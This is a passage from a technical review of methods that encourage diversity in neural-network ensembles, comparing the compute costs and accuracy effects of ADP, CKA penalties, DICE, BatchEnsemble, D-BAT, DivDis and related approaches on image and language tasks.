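Pang and colleagues timed ADP on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images. With five members, the penalty raised the time for an epoch (one pass through the training data) from 204 to 227 seconds, or 11%. With twenty members, it raised the time from 692 to 744 seconds, or 7.5%. Quadrupling the number of members only roughly doubled the extra time, so the cubic term had no visible effect. These are single measurements, but they fit the operation counts.

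With five members, an ordinary epoch takes 41 seconds per network, so the 23 seconds ADP adds would cover a little over half of the training time for a sixth member. With twenty members, ADP adds 52 seconds, which would be enough to train one and a half more.

Smerkous and colleagues measured their CKA energy penalty on ensembles of ResNet-18s, with batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images:

| Members | Time per batch, no penalty | Time per batch, penalty | Memory, no penalty | Memory, penalty |
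|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 ± 33 ms | 163 ± 34 ms | 0.75 GB | 1.65 GB |
| 10 | 297 ± 36 ms | 395 ± 37 ms | 1.35 GB | 3.29 GB |

The penalty more than doubled the measured training time with five members and added a third with ten, but these increases are hard to trust. Without the penalty, doubling the number of members should roughly double the time, but the measured time quadrupled, and the 75 ms figure has a spread of 33 ms. If five members without the penalty took half as long as ten, the penalty would have added only about 10% to the five-member time.

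The absolute increase is more informative than the relative one. It was 88 ms with five members and 98 ms with ten, even though the number of pairs rose from 10 to 45, so the pairwise comparisons cannot explain most of it. A simpler method that pushes members apart without CKA took just as long with five members (163 ms) and somewhat less with ten (346 ms). Much of the slowdown therefore seems to come from linking the members during training, with or without CKA.

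Memory use more than doubled in both cases, because the penalty compares the members at several layers and requires storing the features and tables for each. To limit this overhead, Smerkous and colleagues applied the penalty to only some of the layers of a ResNet-18. The figures without the penalty also assume that all the members are held in memory at once, and training them one at a time would need only a fraction of that memory.

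### Estimating the cost of DICE

Of these three methods, only DICE needs an auxiliary network, its discriminator. *DICE* reports no running times. It states only that the adversarial procedure adds operations during training and leaves inference unchanged.

The extra networks are small. For four ResNet-32s with 64 features each, the discriminator's first layer takes in all the members' features and a 64-number code for the class, and passes them to 256 units:

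$$(4\times 64+64)\times 256 = 81{,}920 \text{ weights}$$

The later layers and the class codes bring the total to about 206,000 weights, and each further member adds 16,384. The information bottleneck, which gives each member its noisy features, adds 64 × (64 + 1 + 100) = 10,560 weights per member. Together these weights add about 13% to the ensemble's 1.89 million parameters, and users can discard them after training. The memory of features from earlier batches holds 102,400 numbers, or 0.4 MB.

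The published settings allow only an estimate of the added arithmetic. A batch has 128 images, and each member draws its noisy features four times per image. For one pair of members, this gives 512 one-image pairs and 2,048 two-image pairs. One forward pass through the discriminator takes about 0.2 million multiplications, and a full training pass takes about three times as many. Four discriminator steps, plus the members' own step with the discriminator held fixed, take 6.3 billion multiplications per batch. The four ResNet-32s take about 108 billion for the same batch.

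Four members form six pairs, and the published description does not specify how many examples from each pair the discriminator processes at every step. The overhead is about 6% if it processes only one pair's worth of examples in total, and about 35% if it processes all six pairs in full. Both figures assume that the discriminator's four steps reuse the feature distributions from a single pass through the members and only draw new noise, as in the published procedure. Rerunning the members for each step would make the overhead much higher.

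Running time could rise more than the operation count does, because the four discriminator steps must run in order and a small network often leaves much of a GPU idle.

### Penalty or extra member?

The extra compute a penalty uses could instead train more members, so a fair comparison gives both options the same amount of compute. The accuracies here are for separate ResNet-32s on CIFAR-100. The last column also matters because, unlike a penalty, an extra member adds compute to every prediction.

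| Ensemble | Accuracy | Gain over four independent members | Extra training cost | GFLOPs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, independent | 77.38% | – | – | 0.56 |
| Four members, ADP | 77.51% | 0.13 points | about 10% | 0.56 |
| Four members, DICE | 77.92% | 0.54 points | 6% to 35% | 0.56 |
| Five members, independent | 77.82% | 0.44 points | 25% | 0.70 |
| Six members, independent | 78.16% | 0.78 points | 50% | 0.84 |

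The 10% figure for ADP comes from Pang and colleagues' timings on slightly smaller networks. Adding a fifth member raises accuracy by 0.44 points for 25% more training, or 0.18 points for every 10%. ADP adds 0.13 points for about 10% more training, which is no better, so even this small amount of extra training is not worthwhile for accuracy on ordinary images.

Training four members with DICE takes less compute than training five independent members if DICE's overhead is below 25%, but the estimate is not enough to tell whether it is. At 35%, DICE would take more compute to train but would still save 0.14 GFLOPs on every prediction. By the same operation counts, that saving would offset the extra training compute after nearly 19 million predictions.

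The comparison shifts in DICE's favour as ensembles grow, because each additional independent member improves accuracy less. Going from eight to ten independent members raises accuracy by only 0.10 points, to 78.59%. The next table estimates how many networks could be trained independently with the resources needed to train each DICE ensemble. The last column gives the smallest independent ensemble that reaches the same accuracy as DICE.

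| Members with DICE | Accuracy | Cost if one pair's worth per step | Cost if all pairs in full | Independent members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.92% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 78.41% | 5.3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 78.83% | 6.3 | 10.1 | more than 10 |
| 10 | 79.35% | 10.4 | 25.8 | more than 10 |

With four or five members, DICE takes about as much compute as adding independent members if its overhead is at the higher estimate, and clearly less if it is at the lower one. (Five independent members are only 0.10 points behind four with DICE, so matching DICE may not require a sixth.) With six members, DICE takes the same compute or less under either estimate. With ten, the 45 pairs could raise training compute 2.6-fold, so a practical version would have to sample pairs instead of processing them all.

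The CKA penalty hardly changes accuracy, so its value depends on whether it helps ensembles recognise unfamiliar images. Smerkous and colleagues trained penalised ensembles of two to five ResNet-18s on TinyImageNet. Two penalised members detected unfamiliar images almost as well as five independent ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.899 versus 0.898 for house numbers and 0.685 versus 0.690 for textures. But the two classified only 59.2% of familiar images correctly, compared with 63.0% for the five. The experiment also didn't test two independent members, which might have detected unfamiliar images just as well as the penalised pair.

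### Memory, waiting and lost flexibility

Penalties generally require training the members simultaneously, which Pang and colleagues acknowledge may take more GPU memory or more machines. If memory is short, they suggest processing the members in turn within each iteration. Each member's gradient still depends on the others' current outputs, so a program would first run every member forward, keeping only the outputs, and then run each member again to update it. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the repeated forward passes add about a third to the total.

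If the members run on separate machines, they have to exchange a little data on every batch. When ADP is used with batches of 128 images and 100 classes, each member sends 12,800 probabilities per batch, or about 51 kilobytes. Ordinary distributed training of a single ResNet-32 exchanges a gradient for each of its 0.47 million weights, which is nearly 2 megabytes.

Waiting is the greater problem, since each batch takes as long as the slowest machine. In the ADP timings, an epoch has 1,563 batches. Five members training independently on five machines would finish it in about 41 seconds. A synchronisation delay of 5 milliseconds per batch would add 8 seconds, or 19%, more than the measured increase from the penalty itself. The whole ensemble also stops if one machine fails.

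Simultaneous training also removes a natural source of diversity. Members trained independently see the data in different random orders, but a penalty that compares their predictions on the same image requires them all to see that image at the same time. Some of the diversity the penalty adds may only replace what this removes.

Independent ensembles are also easy to extend. A team can add a sixth network months later or combine networks it already has. When members are trained with a penalty, each one's training depends on the others, so adding a network requires further joint training, or at least training the new network against the existing members.

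A penalty can also be applied to an ensemble that has already been trained without one. For their TinyImageNet tests, Smerkous and colleagues fine-tuned such an ensemble with a penalty for 30 epochs. Suppose ordinary training takes 200 epochs, as in their CIFAR experiments, and the penalty makes each epoch take 2.2 times as much compute. Fine-tuning with the penalty would then add about 33% to the compute used for ordinary training, while using the penalty throughout would add 120%. All the existing networks must be available for retraining, and they must still share an architecture if the penalty compares them layer by layer.

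Training members one after another, as Abdullayev and colleagues did for time series, avoids simultaneous updates, but all the earlier members must also process every batch so that the new one can be compared with them. If a training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, the overhead for M members is (M − 1)/6, or 50% for four. Four members then take as much computation to train as six independent ones, but in Abdullayev and colleagues' tests four decorrelated members performed about as well as five independent ones. Storing the earlier members' features would remove most of the overhead, but only if the training examples stay fixed. Image training usually crops and flips images at random, so the stored features would no longer match the inputs.

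### Tuning whole ensembles

Tuning may take more compute than everything else. With independent members, the learning rate and other settings can be chosen on a single network. But the right penalty strength depends on how the members interact, so each trial must train a whole ensemble. Trying five strengths with four members means training 20 networks, not counting any overhead.

DICE has many settings to tune: the weights and schedules of its two penalties, the discriminator's learning rate and number of steps, the number of noise samples, the ratio of two-image to one-image pairs, and the clipping threshold. Rame and Cord tuned the new settings on 5% of the training images and had to retune the redundancy weight for each ensemble size. Others can start from these values, but a new data set or architecture may need its own search.

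The CKA penalty also needs a lot of tuning. Smerkous and colleagues had to choose its overall strength, a separate weight for each layer, and two smoothing constants that keep the gradients from exploding. Giving all layers equal weight made the networks difficult to train. They ran an automated search for the small MNIST networks but tried only a few combinations for the larger ones. They warn that the penalty is sensitive to the batch size and the number of ensemble members, so changing either may require tuning again.

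The computation needed for one-off tuning is easier to justify for a model that will make many predictions or that its owners will retrain often. For a single research experiment, that computation would usually be better used to train additional independent members, at least until the ensemble's accuracy levels off.

### Sharing most of the network

Ensemble members can also need less computation and fewer parameters if they share layers. In the branched ensembles of *DICE*, members share every layer except the last block and the classifier. Four branches need 0.28 GFLOPs per prediction, half as much as four separate networks. The number of parameters falls less, from 1.89 million to 1.55 million, because the last block contains most of the weights but accounts for only about a third of the arithmetic.

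Sharing layers makes the members more alike. When trained without a penalty, four branches are 0.6 points less accurate than four separate networks. Training the branches with DICE makes up the difference, and they use half as much computation per prediction as the separate networks. Even without a penalty, branches use computation better than a deeper network does. Three ResNet-32 branches reach 76.28% accuracy with 0.23 GFLOPs, while a single ResNet-110 reaches 76.21% with 0.51 GFLOPs.

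However, the discriminator needs the same amount of computation regardless of how much the members need, so its estimated overhead rises to between 12% and 71% for four branches. Independent training needs seven branches to match four trained with DICE, and seven branches take 43% more computation than four. Training with DICE may therefore take more computation than training the extra branches, although it still saves 30% of the operations on every prediction.

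The extreme case is a set of small heads on one frozen backbone, as in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. Thirty-two linear heads on 512 features and ten classes have 163,840 weights, about 1.5% as many as a ResNet-18. In the two-layer version, the covariance penalty compares 1,024 activations with one another, which takes about a million multiplications per image, or half that if the program exploits symmetry. This is little computation compared with a pass through the backbone, but the heads recover only part of the diversity of separate networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes a related design for small embedded processors, with a penalty that pushes the heads' predictions apart. This design had the fastest inference of the methods compared, including full ensembles.

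BatchEnsemble shares nearly everything. Each member $i$ has the weights

$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where $W$ is a matrix common to all members, $r_i$ and $s_i$ are two short vectors of the member's own, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need 266,240 weights instead of more than a million. The restriction is severe, since a member can only rescale whole rows and columns of the common matrix.

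*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with four separate ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The paper also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network four times with different units randomly switched off. It measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Training time | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement |
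|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 min | 94.1% | 3.4% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11.17 | 18 min | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.022 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 min | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.002 |
| Four separate networks | 44.71 | 75 min | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.037 |

BatchEnsemble avoided almost all the extra parameters of separate networks, but it cut training time by only 19% and performed like a single network. Training was slow because Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every image four times so that each member saw all the data. The original method can split each batch among the members, which is much faster but gives each member a quarter of the examples per step. On heavily corrupted images, accuracy was 54.7% for BatchEnsemble, 55.8% for the single network and 57.5% for separate networks. In a smaller test on MNIST, BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost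 never disagreed.

The original BatchEnsemble study reported better results, with wider networks and at least three times as many epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to scale. They also trained without a diversity penalty, which may help most when members are this similar. Mehrtens and colleagues achieved a gain with noise images in a similar design, which suggests the same.

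## When encouraging diversity helps and when it harms

The same diversity penalty can improve an ensemble of small networks and harm an ensemble of large ones. Abe and colleagues showed this by training 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Most ensembles had four members, but those trained on ImageNet had three. The small networks were LeNet and ResNet-8, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10.

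### Four output penalties, two sizes of network

Every ensemble minimised

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell(f_i, y) + \gamma D$$

where $D$ is a measure of diversity. At γ = 0 this is ordinary training, a negative γ rewards diversity, and a positive γ discourages it. (One general formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts the text around it.) When $D$ is the Jensen gap, the objective is generalised negative correlation learning with λ = −γ.

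Abe and colleagues trained ensembles with encouragement to be diverse, using four measures of diversity. They checked whether each ensemble's accuracy was more than two standard errors above or below that of ordinary ensembles. The table counts the ensembles that were better, not clearly different, and worse.

| Diversity measure | Small networks: better / similar / worse | Large networks: better / similar / worse |
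|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 8 / 23 |
| Scaled variance of the true class's probability | 20 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 25 |
| Entropy of the average minus average entropy | 16 / 3 / 1 | 7 / 10 / 17 |
| Distance of each member from the average of the others | 10 / 2 / 11 | 1 / 12 / 18 |

Overall, encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles and worsened 61% of 134 large-network ones. The last measure was an exception among small networks, where it hurt about as often as it helped. The paper's tables disagree slightly. One gives 78% instead of 73%, and the counts above give 62% instead of 61%.

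These percentages pool many penalty strengths, including high ones that nobody would keep after tuning, so they don't show how likely a well-tuned penalty is to help. The standard errors may also be too small on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary ensembles of four seem to come from a pool of only five networks and so share most of their members. Neither problem explains why small and large networks responded in opposite directions.

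On ImageNet, Abe and colleagues tested only the Jensen gap, using ResNet-18s. Accuracy was 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% at γ = −0.5 and 70.16% at γ = −0.9. Each accuracy is reported as a single figure, so the first drop could be noise. Learner collusion, which sets in as γ approaches −1, may explain part of the second drop.

Cross-entropy, the Brier score and calibration error followed the same pattern as accuracy, and so did accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. The pattern also appeared outside image recognition, on a tabular data set describing patches of forest. Networks with two layers of 32 units improved steadily as the reward for diversity grew, while networks with eight layers of 1,024 units got steadily worse. With eight layers of 512 units, a mild reward helped and a strong one hurt.

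Discouraging diversity had nearly the opposite effect to encouraging it. It worsened 56% of the small-network ensembles and improved only 4%, but about three quarters of the large-network ensembles did as well or better. The ResNet-18 ensemble with the lowest test loss on CIFAR-10 was trained with diversity discouraged. Abe and colleagues suggest that discouraging diversity reduces the members' variance, much as making the networks larger would, but they did not test this.

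### Why confident networks lose

Their explanation for the harm to large networks combines three claims:

1. Large networks make most of their predictions correctly and with high confidence.
2. A penalty cannot single out the test images that an ensemble would get wrong, so it also spreads predictions that were right.
3. If all members already give the true class a probability near 1, any spread lowers the average.

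There is good evidence of high confidence, though it is less extreme on ImageNet than one might expect. An ensemble of ResNet-50s made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. Slightly more than half of all its predictions were therefore both confident and correct, which left room for useful disagreement on the rest.

To find out where a penalty increases disagreement, Abe and colleagues measured the Jensen gap on every test image in penalised ensembles, then checked whether an ordinary ensemble classified the same image correctly. The ordinary ensemble was right on most of the images where disagreement increased. But this was also true of ResNet-8 ensembles, which benefited from the penalty, and of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that depend on diversity. Poor targeting therefore cannot by itself explain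 why the penalty's effect depends on network size; it must also do more harm in large networks.

Encouraging diversity can hurt an ensemble whose members are already confident and correct, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose four members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, so their cross-entropy is 0.010. If one of them drops to 0.6, the average member loss rises by 0.125, while the Jensen gap rises by only 0.022, so the ensemble's loss rises by 0.104 (figures are rounded). The other three cannot raise their probabilities enough to make up the difference. By contrast, two members at 0.5 can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing their average probability.

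This explains a loss of confidence better than it explains a loss of accuracy. In the example, the ensemble still gives the true class a probability of 0.89, so its answer remains correct. Accuracy falls only if the spread is large enough to change the predicted class, or if training for diversity makes the members worse in some other way. The second possibility is plausible for networks that can fit their training data almost perfectly, since they can disagree on that data only by fitting it worse.

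If encouraging diversity harms large networks because probabilities have an upper limit, large networks without that limit should be able to benefit from it. Abe and colleagues tested this by training WideResNet-28-10s and 161-layer DenseNets on class labels with squared error, as if the task were regression. The outputs are then unbounded, and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles, and stronger encouragement produced larger gains. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the networks were as large as those that the penalties had harmed.

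A test with label smoothing was less convincing. Smoothing makes networks less confident, which should make diversity less harmful. The main text describes smoothed networks as less susceptible to this harm, but the appendix reports no significant change, and performance still fell as diversity rose. The smoothing may have been too weak, because with ten classes the target for the true class was still about 0.91, which leaves the predicted probability little room to rise above it.

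### Stronger members or more varied ones

Combining networks with different architectures can also make an ensemble diverse without a training penalty. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. Most of these ensembles mixed architectures of similar quality. At the same average member loss, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions.

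They then varied the size of the members directly. As ResNets became wider or deeper, their ensembles kept improving, while diversity first rose and then fell. With simpler classifiers built on random features, diversity increased with size until the members could fit all their training data, then declined. Random forests never reached the stage where diversity declines, and the most diverse forest performed best.

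For someone with a fixed budget, this suggests comparing a diversity penalty with a better architecture as well as an extra ensemble member. It does not show that similarity itself is useful, since the strongest networks agree largely because they are right more often.

### Do ADP and feature penalties escape?

ADP was not among the four penalties. Its determinant ignores the true class, so the argument about spread does not apply to it. But ADP also requires an entropy term, which lowers the probability of the true class and leaves the ensemble badly underconfident until it is rescaled.

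Penalties on features are less likely to do harm than penalties on outputs, because members can compute different features and still all give the true class a probability near 1. Abe and colleagues did not test feature penalties in their experiments. In their survey of earlier work, they found significant gains only for small networks or for methods that used extra training data, and they listed *DICE* in the second group. That seems to be a mistake, since DICE trains on the same labelled images as its baseline.

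The accuracy gains of DICE are thus a possible but unclear counterexample. A ResNet-32 has about 0.47 million weights, compared with 11 million in a ResNet-18, so most of the evidence for DICE comes from networks closer to the small end of the range. These results don't show whether DICE worked because it acts on features or because its networks were small.

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested a feature penalty on larger networks, training ten ResNet-18s one after another on ten ImageNet classes. For each batch, Yunis picked one earlier member at random and added to the loss the linear CKA between that member and the network in training, averaged over several layers. Using only one earlier member saved memory.

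Yunis used linear probing to test how much the networks had learned, freezing them and training a linear classifier on their combined features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table shows the classifier's accuracy over five runs.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1 ± 0.6% |
| Ten independent networks | 29.8 ± 0.4% |
| Ten networks with the CKA penalty | 35.7 ± 0.3% |

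The gain of 5.9 points is far larger than the spread between runs and the gains from the penalties on ordinary test accuracy. But linear probing trains one classifier on all the features together, so it can use complementary evidence that averaging predictions would discard. The result shows that the penalty made the features more useful for a new task. It doesn't show whether the averaged predictions improved on the original task, where the CKA penalty of Smerkous and colleagues barely changed performance.

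### No gain in language modelling

The CKA penalty did not help when Yunis applied it to language models. Each ensemble had six small models, trained on simple children's stories and tested on predicting text from the Simple English Wikipedia. Yunis also tried negative correlation learning (NCL), again training the members one after another to avoid the collapse that joint training can cause. Unlike classic NCL, the loss rewarded each new model for deviating from its average with one earlier model. Two further methods gave more weight to tokens (words or parts of words) that an earlier model had predicted wrongly or was unsure about.

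| Training | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Independent | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| NCL, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on earlier errors, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on uncertain tokens, two versions | 7.65 |

Lower is better. No version of the CKA penalty beat independent training, and NCL made no significant difference. The slightly lower figures in the last two rows come from the best of many settings, so they are probably a little too low.

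Yunis found a likely reason for the failure of CKA by comparing the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to the members' features, which indicate how the rest of each network uses those features. In the image networks, the penalty changed both the features and these gradients. In the language models, it made the features less similar but left the gradients as similar as before. The language models had apparently rearranged their features without changing how they used them. CKA can fall when this happens, which is a known weakness of the measure. Yunis suspects that language modelling leaves little of a network's capacity for learning an alternative.

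Abe and colleagues' explanation does not cover these results. In natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 7.68 means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 1 in 2,200. The models were very far from being confident and right, so the members had plenty of room to differ and NCL did no harm. But it did not help either. Room for disagreement seems to be necessary for a penalty to help, but it is not enough. The test may also be insensitive, since models that predict a text this badly could all be failing because they never saw anything like it in training.

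### When the training data allow two answers

Disagreement is more valuable when the training labels fit several different rules. Yunis shows this with images that each join a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. Ordinary networks use only the digit, so swapping the vehicles doesn't change their answers, but swapping the digits makes nearly all of them wrong. Training the ensemble's members independently does not fix this, because they all learn the same easy rule.

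Yunis trained a series of networks on these images and barred each one from using the most important directions in the weights of its predecessor. Later networks came to rely on the vehicles, and swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images. These networks were less accurate on ordinary test images, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than digits. An ensemble judged only on ordinary images would do better without them, but they become useful if digits and vehicles are no longer linked. When Yunis applied the same method to ResNet-18s, it did about as well as independent training (30.4% against 29.8% in the probing test).

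Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled examples to decide where members should disagree. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced D-BAT in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains members one after another to fit the labelled data while disagreeing on the unlabelled data. With two classes, the disagreement term for members with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the first class is

$$-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big]$$

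The expression in brackets is the probability that the two members would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Lee, Yao and Finn proposed the other method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It trains several heads on one network and minimises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data. Suppose the labelled photographs are the earlier ones of cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones show all four combinations of animal and background equally often. If two heads both classify by background, they always agree, and the mutual information between their predictions is 1 bit. If one classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

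DivDis can estimate the mutual information between its heads' predictions without a discriminator. The predictions are class probabilities, so it averages the joint probabilities over a batch and puts them into the formula for mutual information. The joint distribution of two heads has four entries when there are two classes, but it would have 10,000 with 100 classes, and a single batch would give a much poorer estimate. After training, DivDis uses a few labelled examples to choose the best head instead of averaging the heads, so diversity serves to provide alternatives to choose from.

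Methods such as D-BAT and DivDis avoid the poor targeting that Abe and colleagues found. The ensemble members can keep their confident, correct predictions on the labelled images, and have to differ only on images whose class the labels do not determine. According to Abe and colleagues' survey, D-BAT raised accuracy by about 1% on five of six data sets and by up to 10% on the sixth, and DivDis improved accuracy on the group of examples where accuracy is lowest.

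The benefit depends on having the right unlabelled data. If all the unlabelled cows also stood on grass, each photograph would have only one sensible answer, and rewarding disagreement would push some members towards wrong answers. Yunis objects that such methods require a sample from the conditions in which people will use the model, and that those conditions may be unknown during training.

### When people disagree about the label

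Some tasks have no single correct answer. For example, people often disagree about whether a message is offensive, and a useful model might predict that 60% of readers would object to it. The best probability is then well below 1, so the members' predictions can vary both above and below it.

Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, studied this case on four data sets of abusive or offensive text. They trained language classifiers on labels from randomly chosen annotators, then froze them and learned only how many to include and how much weight $w_k$ to give each. Their diversity term is

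$$s\sum_{k,l} w_k w_l\,\lVert p_k - p_l\rVert_1$$

averaged over the examples, where $p_k$ holds the class probabilities from member $k$. Setting $s$ to −1 favours members that disagree, and setting it to +1 favours members that agree. Validation data decide which to use.

Neither rewarding nor suppressing disagreement was reliably better. Cui and colleagues compared the two on each data set with three versions of the cross-entropy loss. Rewarding disagreement gave a lower, and therefore better, cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution of labels in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The results were most erratic for hate speech about Brexit, where only about one message in eleven was hateful. With one version of the loss, rewarding disagreement gave a cross-entropy of 0.35 and suppressing it gave 0.45, but with another version the figures were 0.66 and 0.37.

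The complete method predicted the annotators' distributions much better than earlier methods. On abusive dialogue, its cross-entropy was 0.21, compared with 0.56 for the strongest earlier ensemble, though its classification performance was slightly worse. Most of that improvement cannot come from the diversity term, because adding the term to the main objective lowered cross-entropy by only 0.10 with $s$ = −1 and raised it by 0.01 with $s$ = +1, averaged over the data sets.

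Because the members were frozen, these experiments concern selecting members and provide little evidence about training them to differ. A single network can also output 60% without any disagreement, and cross-entropy depends only on the members' average prediction. Variety among the members is therefore one way to match a divided audience, but not a necessary one.

### Choosing the amount of diversity

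If the right amount of diversity varies this much, one option is to tune it on held-out data. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) does this without a diversity penalty. Practitioners usually tune weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the stopping time and the temperature on a single network. The paper instead tunes them on the validation loss of the whole ensemble. Members may then overfit a little, as long as averaging cancels enough of the resulting errors.

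On image, graph, table and text tasks, joint tuning generally matched or beat individual tuning, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The benefits were clearest for the stopping time and the temperature, which also take little extra computation to tune jointly. Joint tuning of weight decay takes far more computation, and its effects were more mixed and mostly on calibration. The ensemble needs some validation data that no member trained on. The paper proposes partly overlapping validation sets, so that each member can still train on some examples that others hold out.

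Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, instead make the level of diversity an explicit setting. Their members share nearly all their weights. Each has its own final classifier and its own set of scales, between 0 and 1, which determine how strongly it uses each shared feature. For a feature to which the members give the scales $s_1,\dots,s_M$, the penalty is

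$$\lambda\sum_{m}\ln\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Minimising this term makes the scales unequal, so that some members rely on the feature and others ignore it. A low temperature τ makes the incentive to specialise much stronger. With two members and λ = 1, equal scales give −1.39 at any τ, while scales of 0.9 and 0.1 give −1.54 at τ = 1 and −8.0 at τ = 0.1.

On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10s, changing τ moved the ensemble steadily along a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The similarity of the members' scales also correlated with the Jensen gap, at about 0.85 in magnitude, so a user can estimate the diversity of the predictions from the weights alone.

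In that setting, four members at τ = 0.1 reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for four separate networks, but had a higher calibration error (5.1% against 3.3%). The four members needed a quarter of the parameters that the separate networks did, but slightly more training time and over three times the training memory. Across six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the separate networks were more accurate in four, and the shared design was more accurate in the two that used the WideResNet.

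These results show that a large network can be accurate when trained with a diversity penalty. They do not necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues, because this penalty acts on the use of features rather than on the predictions, and members that share nearly everything start out much more alike than separate networks do. It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Varying λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed accuracy by less than a point, and Suteu and Şerban conclude that τ alone determines the outcome. But their comparison included no run at λ = 0, so the penalty may have had little effect on accuracy.

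According to Suteu and Şerban, too much diversity harms networks that have already learned good features. They raised τ to 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and to 1 on ImageNet when converting pretrained vision transformers into ensembles, which weakens the pressure to specialise. With pretrained convolutional networks, they kept τ at 0.1 but cut λ to a hundredth of the value they used when training from scratch. On ImageNet, the converted transformer ensemble had a calibration error of 1.1%, against 4.1% for a single model. But it was worse than the single model at telling unfamiliar images from similar familiar ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.780 against 0.790, while four separately fine-tuned models reached 0.802. The converted ensemble's members, like heads on a frozen network, can differ only in how they use the features they share.
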